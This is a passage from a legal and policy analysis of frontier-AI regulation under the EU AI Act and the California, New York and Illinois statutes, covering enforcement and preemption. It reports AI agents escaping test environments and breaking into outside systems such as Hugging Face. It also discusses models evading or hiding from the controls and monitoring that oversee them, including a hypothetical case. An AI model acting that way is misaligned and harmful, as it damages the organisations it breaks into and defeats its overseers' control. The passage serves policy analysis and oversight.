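Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI, and that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty seems odd, because the Act binds Meta whether or not it signs, and without the code it has less guidance on what will satisfy the regulator. The complaint about scope is stronger, because the Act does not mention many of the code's measures, and a company may prefer to argue about a short statute than about a long list of promises. Christoph still counted Meta as a non-signatory in May 2026.

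Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, also in July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. The company must still obey Article 53, so it has to show by other means that its documentation and copyright policy comply. xAI found the rules on catastrophic risk easier to accept than those on copyright, perhaps because a large developer already does much of the safety work, while a copyright rule restricts the data it can train on.

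### From conversation to fine

In the year before enforcement began, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers explained their practices and staff suggested improvements. According to the Commission, these remain the Office's "first tool of choice", and the Office uses its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

The first formal step is a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91*, which reproduces the current law, requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information sought, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A company may have its lawyers reply but remains fully responsible for what they write. The Commission can also send a request when prompted by the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise it.

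If the answers don't settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the provider must give them access. Before August 2026, it depended on providers cooperating voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing models from both companies. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that nobody had said which configuration of Anthropic's model ENISA had, or what would happen if the tests found a serious problem. The configuration matters because safeguards can change the results.

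The Commission can then order corrective measures, up to a recall of the model. A company can instead offer binding commitments, which lets both sides avoid a long case. An order to leave a market of about 450 million people would cost many developers more than a fine.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million for a deliberate or negligent breach, or for refusing to answer a request, allow an evaluation or carry out an ordered measure. An early fine is unlikely because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice.

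Businesses that build on a model have a right to complain about its provider. A well-supported complaint could give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry, according to Mondaq, which publishes briefings by law firms. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Such outside information matters because the office is so short of staff.

The amendments of 2026, known as the Omnibus, did not change this part of the Act. They postponed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, to 2 December 2027, and those on high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of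 the people shown. The delay helps companies that use AI for sensitive purposes more than the developers of the underlying models.

### The first requests, August to November 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers and who describes dealing with the office on their behalf. The briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The confusion may have arisen because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, according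 to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

Accounts also differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq's briefing says that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, apart from those that received questions about security. But the Commission told reporters on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies in total, across both subjects. Virkkunen said in an October interview, carried in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (2026), that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received the security questions and about 20 others had received those on copyright and training data. Her numbers fit the Commission's total and are more reliable than Mondaq's.

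The security questions covered whether models can break out of their test environments, who outside the company evaluates them, and how the company monitors their use. The Commission enclosed guidance on carrying out an external evaluation. According to the same briefing, the companies in the other group had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. They could easily have avoided a formal demand, since the AI Office had spent a year offering to talk.

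Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient, because a company may decline to answer a simple request about some AI systems that the AI Office supervises and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. Requests about models come under Article 91, which says the provider "shall supply the information requested". dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) likewise describes the requests as binding. In the same interview, Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients. She also said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

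Before the August requests, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, had warned against letting headlines drive enforcement. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), she urged the Commission not to spend all its resources on hacking and loss of control, and to look at fundamental rights and harm to society as well. The requests partly address her concern, since about twice as many companies received questions on copyright as on security. However, the reported subjects do not include discrimination or the other effects on fundamental rights that she had in mind.

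OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission in July on break-ins by AI agents at the two companies, and Commission officials told the press that they were in talks with both, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, says that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

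The requests covered how many incidents there had been, which had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), from the French technology site KultureGeek, reports that each company received two requests in all and that the replies arrived on 24 November. No other outlet seems to give that date.

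A request for information comes before a formal investigation and does not accuse a company of a breach, so the word "investigating" can mislead here. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had not ruled on or fined either company, and the legal question on which both cases depend was still open.

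### Does the Act reach a model still under test?

Lawmakers wanted the Act to regulate products without burdening research. Article 2 therefore excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, except for "testing in real world conditions".

Some lawyers conclude that the Act cannot apply to a model that breaks out during a test, because the company has not yet sold it to anyone. A Commission official reads the Act differently, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the case of Hugging Face.

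The duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks are meant to prevent accidents. Under this reading, they would begin only when the model escapes, so the company couldn't have breached them beforehand. Little would remain to enforce except the duty to report what happened. The reading also fits poorly with the text, in which a model reaches the market when a company supplies it for distribution or use in the course of business. An escaped model affects the firms it breaks into, but nobody has supplied it to them.

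The exception for real-world testing helps the Commission somewhat, more against Anthropic than against OpenAI. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic's testing partner had misconfigured the environment, so a model meant to be in a simulation had real internet access. In a literal sense, the conditions were real. OpenAI's models first had to get past the barriers around an isolated environment. But the Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. That describes a planned trial, so a company whose test went wrong could fairly say that it never started real-world testing.

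Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins could also be treated as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The word "development" in Article 55 matters here, because if a provider has to assess the risks that arise while it develops a model, then poor containment during development is itself a breach, whether or not the model escapes. The Commission has stated that different stages in a model's development are not different models, so the version under test and the version later on sale would count as the same model. Virkkunen also says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

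The companies' best reply is that Article 2 determines when the Act applies, so a duty in Article 55 can't extend to activities that Article 2 excludes. On this view, "development" means further work on a model that is already on sale. This reading is coherent but would leave a serious gap, because the Act would not cover the most capable models in the months when their developers understand them least. The Court of Justice often interprets EU laws in light of their purpose, which favours the Commission. But the companies can also appeal to purpose, because the research exclusion was meant to leave laboratories alone.

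Whether the exclusion for activity before a model reaches the market applies may depend largely on facts that the companies' replies should supply. The exclusion would be hard to invoke for a model that was already on sale when it was involved in a break-in. The same might be true if staff were already using the model in their everyday work, since the company could then have put it into service internally. The break-ins took place before 2 August 2026. The duties already applied then, but the Commission had no power to fine, so the companies could argue that it can't now punish them for that period. That argument wouldn't cover false answers to the autumn's requests.

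Politics may affect the timetable. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension. The Commission still has a reason to open a case even if it might lose, because until a court settles the scope of the research exclusion, every developer can plan its tests as if the Act doesn't cover them.

### The example developer under the Act

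Suppose the example developer already sells older models in Europe, has signed the whole code, and has not yet released the model that broke in. Under the Commission's broader reading, the developer should have assessed the risk of an escape and secured its test environment before the test began. Once it knew that its model had caused a serious cybersecurity breach, it would have five days to send the AI Office a first report. It would not have to tell the organisation whose system the model entered, because Article 55 requires reports only to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities.

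If the companies' reading is right, the developer would have no obligations for this model until release. It would then have to assess the risk that the break-in revealed and convince the AI Office that it had dealt with that risk. A company that was confident of this reading might still report early, because staying silent achieves little if the victim publishes the story, and the AI Office will later judge the company's candour as well as its model.

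The maximum fine is 3 percent of €40 billion, or €1.2 billion, which is about eleven days of the company's turnover. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission would have to set the actual fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and give the company credit for its commitments under the code. The same maximum applies to a misleading answer to a request for information, so the company could be fined for such an answer even if it won the argument about the research exclusion.

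## What state laws in California, New York and Illinois require

The EU AI Act barely mentions what developers do with models internally, which has led to the European argument about models still under test. California's law on frontier developers explicitly covers that stage, and New York and Illinois have based their own laws on it. California's law imposes much lighter duties than the Act, partly because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier.

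### The bill that failed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have placed duties on firms that sell computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field.

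Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, calls the liability strict, which would mean that a victim need not prove carelessness. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, more cautiously calls it "a form of liability", which fits better because the final text asked developers to take reasonable care.

The state Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 in August 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic, which had won several changes to the text, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The California Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto and later argued that the bill would have put the state's place as the world's AI hub at "tremendous risk" (CalChamber (2024)).

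Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he wrote that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security".

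That objection makes sense for most harms, since a small model that helps decide who gets hospital treatment can hurt more people than a huge one that drafts emails. It is weaker for the harms SB 1047 targeted, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, because the danger there depends on what a model can do, and training computation is at least a rough guide to that. A year later Newsom signed a law that also picks out models by size.

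### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement, oversight board or new liability for harm a model causes. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it and OpenAI opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later training to adjust the finished model. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers need a safety framework. A laboratory with billions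 from investors but no product yet could therefore train one of the most capable models in the world and have to do little more than publish a basic report on release, make honest public statements and report serious incidents.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. Another topic is the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the systems that oversee it.

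These requirements concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

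By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report, which can be a model card, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role outsiders played in them. Google's three-week delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro broke no law in 2025 but would be harder to defend now. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models.

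Developers must report incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks or breaches of the Act. A developer may not punish them for going to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, and it may not use a contract to silence them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds the same problem has to rely on California's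 general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can enforce the developers' duties, by asking a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### What the company still decides

California's SB 53 lists the topics a company's framework must cover but leaves almost all of the answers to the company, which chooses the thresholds, tests, safeguards and outside evaluators. The law doesn't bar the release of models above a set level of danger, so a company can release a model that can break into hardened systems and still comply if its framework allows it.

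SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework, but the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and it required only that publication for such a change.

A developer still has less freedom than it had under a voluntary policy. It can now be penalized for breaking its own rules. It can also be penalized for a materially misleading statement about following them, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Each time it weakens its rules, it also leaves a dated public explanation that journalists, investors and rival companies can read.

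The state laws may lead developers to write vaguer frameworks. A precise promise is easy to break and therefore easy to penalise, so a careful lawyer will prefer "we will apply appropriate safeguards" to a list of them. The EU code encourages precision, since its signatories have to define their levels of risk in advance, and most of the large developers have only one framework to satisfy both the code and the state laws.

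In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with "High" hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and it did not believe this one could. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

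Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the episode was embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". A spokesperson for the attorney general said the office was committed to enforcing state law, but the office has announced no action on the complaint. OpenAI had a reasonable argument, but it also wrote the disputed sentence. A court would have to decide how far a company may rely on unclear wording in its own rule, and the statute offers little guidance.

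### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. That version went further than SB 53 because it prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature rewrite it to be more like California's law, and the rewrite removed the prohibition. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its statement of purpose is nearly identical to California's, including the remark that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

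New York's amendments to the RAISE Act also changed the definition of a large developer, basing it on revenue, as California does, instead of computing power (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, 72 hours rather than 15 days, but it may not always fall first. Hochul's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), starts the clock when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from discovery. A company that investigates for a month before reaching a conclusion could therefore miss California's deadline and still meet New York's.

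The larger difference is that New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to run the law and write detailed rules. Large developers had to start registering in November 2026, before the law's start on 1 January. The office can tighten requirements without waiting for the legislature, which California's emergency office cannot do. Davis Polk notes that New York's office may also accept a federal law or guidance in place of the state's incident reports, which would spare companies some duplication if Washington sets a national standard.

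Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same definitions and thresholds as the California and New York laws, but only the Illinois law requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. It also regulates the auditor's access, record keeping and the publication of results (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). Most of SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement takes effect a year later and, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), so does the duty to have a framework.

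In California and New York, the state learns that a company has broken its framework from the company, a whistleblower or the news. Illinois addresses this weakness with an audit, in which someone outside the company will check for violations. The auditor still measures the company against rules the company wrote, so a company with a weak framework can pass, and readers may well overestimate what a clean audit shows.

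| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits a year later |
| Deadline for a critical incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that it occurred | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
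| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The July break-in and the limits of SB 53

California's SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack, though Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

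Snow's answer follows from how the law defines a critical safety incident. The definition includes theft of model weights, tampering with them, or a loss of control, if any of these leads to death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which means more than 50 victims or $1 billion of damage. Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion.

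That leaves a fourth kind, which requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, not their honesty, so the exception for tests might not apply. It is harder to say whether the models deceived anyone and whether the risk of catastrophe rose materially. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, looked at all three state laws and thought the answer was "far from clear". Snow's confidence seems a little premature, at least until someone has checked the models' behaviour against that definition.

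A reporting threshold that is met mainly after people have died is a poor fit for a law meant to warn the government early. The drafters had a reason for setting it high, since an office that receives a report for every odd thing a model does will soon stop reading them. But the EU's code calls for a report when a model may have caused a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one has died, and that would have covered this case.

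OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had fought a year before (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The request would help OpenAI commercially, because it was already paying for new monitoring and slower training, and a tougher law would put the same costs on its competitors, especially burdening smaller ones. That doesn't make the request wrong, and lawmakers would have to judge each proposed change by its effect on the risk.

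On 4 September, the lawmakers behind the three statutes, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on the leading companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). Each had helped turn voluntary policies into law, but they now wanted a new voluntary promise, presumably because companies can agree to a pact in weeks and their legislatures could not amend a statute that fast.

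California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) at the end of September, and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support such a claim. Public nuisance is an old doctrine, more familiar from pollution cases, about conduct that endangers a whole community.

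The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, told the public it had them under control, and failed to comply with its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits companies from failing to follow their published frameworks. However, OpenAI's framework at the time was mostly about whether a model was safe to release, so there may have been little in it that a badly guarded test could violate. The older laws don't depend on a company's written policies.

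They also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, and wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines are modest, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations.

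According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on these claims.

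By early December, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced no penalty under SB 53. Outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has filed an incident report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and the first will show at least whether any reports were filed.

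### California's laws on outside auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent checks of AI companies. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary scheme, starting on 1 January 2027, in which the state's Government Operations Agency recognises "independent verification organizations". An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes these as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system does better than the legal minimum.

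Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813, and AI safety groups supported it. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the auditing bills, while several technology trade associations opposed SB 813. The two developers will have to hire an auditor under Illinois law from 2028, and within three weeks of the signing they had also promised to do so under the White House Accord. An official list of qualified auditors makes hiring one easier and the audit more convincing to customers. Trade associations speak mainly for companies that have no such obligation and don't want one.

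Critics worry about how this kind of scheme would affect lawsuits. McNerney's first proposal, in 2025, would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or damage. That would have let a private body paid by the industry decide whether victims could recover compensation. Even without formal protection, a company's lawyers can show a jury a favourable report as evidence of reasonable care. The reply is that victims' lawyers can use an unfavourable report in the same way, and that without auditors a jury can only choose between each side's experts. This is a good reply where audits are compulsory, but in a voluntary scheme a company that expects a bad result can choose not to be audited, so the reports that reach court will tend to be favourable.

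The other worry is independence, since an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bad securities whose issuers paid their fees. Defenders of the California laws can point out that companies also pay their financial auditors, and that this system works tolerably because the state sets standards and can exclude auditors who break them. AB 1405 is an attempt to do the same for AI. But AI auditors don't yet have the detailed common standards that accountants use, and mostly rely on the developer's own framework. Few people outside the AI laboratories have the skills to do these audits, and many of those who do used to work in one.

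### The example developer under the three laws

The example developer used 3×10^26 operations for training and has a turnover of $40 billion, which makes it a large frontier developer in all three states. If its model entered another organisation's system and did nothing else, the developer probably has no incident to report to any of them, because nobody was hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion, and an intrusion alone is not on the list of reportable incidents.

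Suppose instead that the company finds from its logs that the model hid its activity from the staff monitoring it, and concludes that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. If that happens in December 2026, the company must tell California's emergency office within 15 days but doesn't have to tell New York or Illinois. From January 2027, it must also tell New York's Department of Financial Services and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. None of these reporting duties requires it to tell the organisation whose system the model entered. Under the Commission's reading of the EU Act, the company would have to tell the AI Office about the break-in within five days, whether or not the model had hidden anything.

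California can also seek up to $1 million if a developer's framework commits it to strengthen its protections before resuming training and it resumes without doing so. Breaking the 2023 White House promises carried no penalty. A first violation in all three states would cost the company at most $3 million, which it earns in about 40 minutes. A repeat offence would raise the maximum to $7 million. The maximum under the EU Act, 3 percent of turnover, would be $1.2 billion for this company, about 400 times the $3 million. But the state penalties apply per violation, so a company that broke several promises, or made several misleading statements about keeping them, could owe a multiple of these sums.

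## The contest over whether federal law should override the states

Congress can override the state laws on frontier developers. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over any state law that conflicts with it, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, and courts can infer preemption when a company could not obey both laws or when the state law would obstruct what Congress set out to do.

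A federal floor sets a minimum and leaves stricter state rules in force, while a federal ceiling overrides them. Suppose the example developer has an incident on 1 March 2027 that New York requires it to report within 72 hours, and Congress has set a national deadline of 15 days. Under a floor, the company must report to New York by 4 March and to the federal government by 16 March. Under a ceiling, New York's deadline is void and the company must report only to the federal government, by 16 March. The choice matters only when the state rule is stricter. If the federal deadline were 72 hours and New York's were 15 days, the company would have to report within 72 hours either way.

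### The moratorium, the order and the framework

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The margin slightly overstates the opposition, because senators who had backed the idea also voted to remove it after a compromise fell apart.

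President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which required the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money left over once the networks themselves are paid for.

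New York finished its RAISE Act three months after the order and Illinois passed its law in the summer, so the threat did not deter the states that most wanted to regulate frontier developers. Informal pressure worked better in Utah, which the president's own party runs. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill there much like California's law. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate.

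On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework proposing what Congress should enact. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the proposal would bar states from regulating the development of AI, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States also could not unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. They could still enforce general child-protection laws, including against AI-generated abuse material. Because frontier safety laws regulate development, the framework would preempt all three of them.

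### Colorado changes its law before a court can rule

The administration's main target in court was a different kind of statute, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The act required companies that build or use such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations, and the legislature later postponed its start to June 2026.

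xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act. No court had ruled on either suit when Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law relies on notice, meaning that companies tell people about the use of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

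The suits may have hastened the change, but the governor had disliked the act from the start and the legislature had already delayed it, so neither needed much pressure. Colorado's retreat also left the federal government without a precedent to use against California, New York or Illinois.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced its 2024 act seven weeks earlier. The reasoning comes from the December order, under which the commission was to explain when a state law that makes a company alter a model's truthful output would force it to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. Whatever its merits against an anti-discrimination law, this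 theory hardly applies to SB 53, which requires companies to publish and report information and does not regulate what a model tells its users.

### Whether a president or an agency can do it alone

EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has opposed each of these moves for the same reason. After the December order he wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", and in July EPIC told the Federal Trade Commission that the agency has no power to preempt state law either.

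He is right on the main point. A state statute remains in force until a legislature repeals it, Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down, and an executive order does none of these. The administration can reply that its order only directs lawyers to argue that the Constitution or existing federal law already displaces some state rules, which any litigant may do. That argument is reasonable but hard to win. The Constitution limits how far states can discriminate against interstate trade or burden it, which explains why the March framework stresses that AI development crosses state lines. But most large industries cross state lines, and in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California animal-welfare rule that affected farms in other states.

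An agency is in a stronger position than a president if Congress has given it power to make binding regulations, because a valid regulation can displace state law. A policy statement is weaker, since it only announces how the agency reads a statute, and a judge may read the statute differently. The broadband condition raises the separate question of whether a president may attach new terms to money Congress has already appropriated.

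By the end of November 2026, no court had accepted these theories against a state's AI law. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The executive measures have still had some effect, because a state legislature unsure whether its law will survive, or whether it will lose a grant, has a reason to write a milder law.

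### The Obernolte–Trahan proposals

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a House Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the bill would have preempted for three years state laws on the development of AI models, established CAISI in statute and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The bill would have left state laws on the use of AI in place.

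Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", because the draft contained similar duties and state attorneys general could enforce them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and it contained no equivalent requirement.

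Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling", Roll Call reported. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze and warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to challenge other state measures. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

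Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, the sponsors attribute the narrower preemption to seven weeks of comments. The release quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed.

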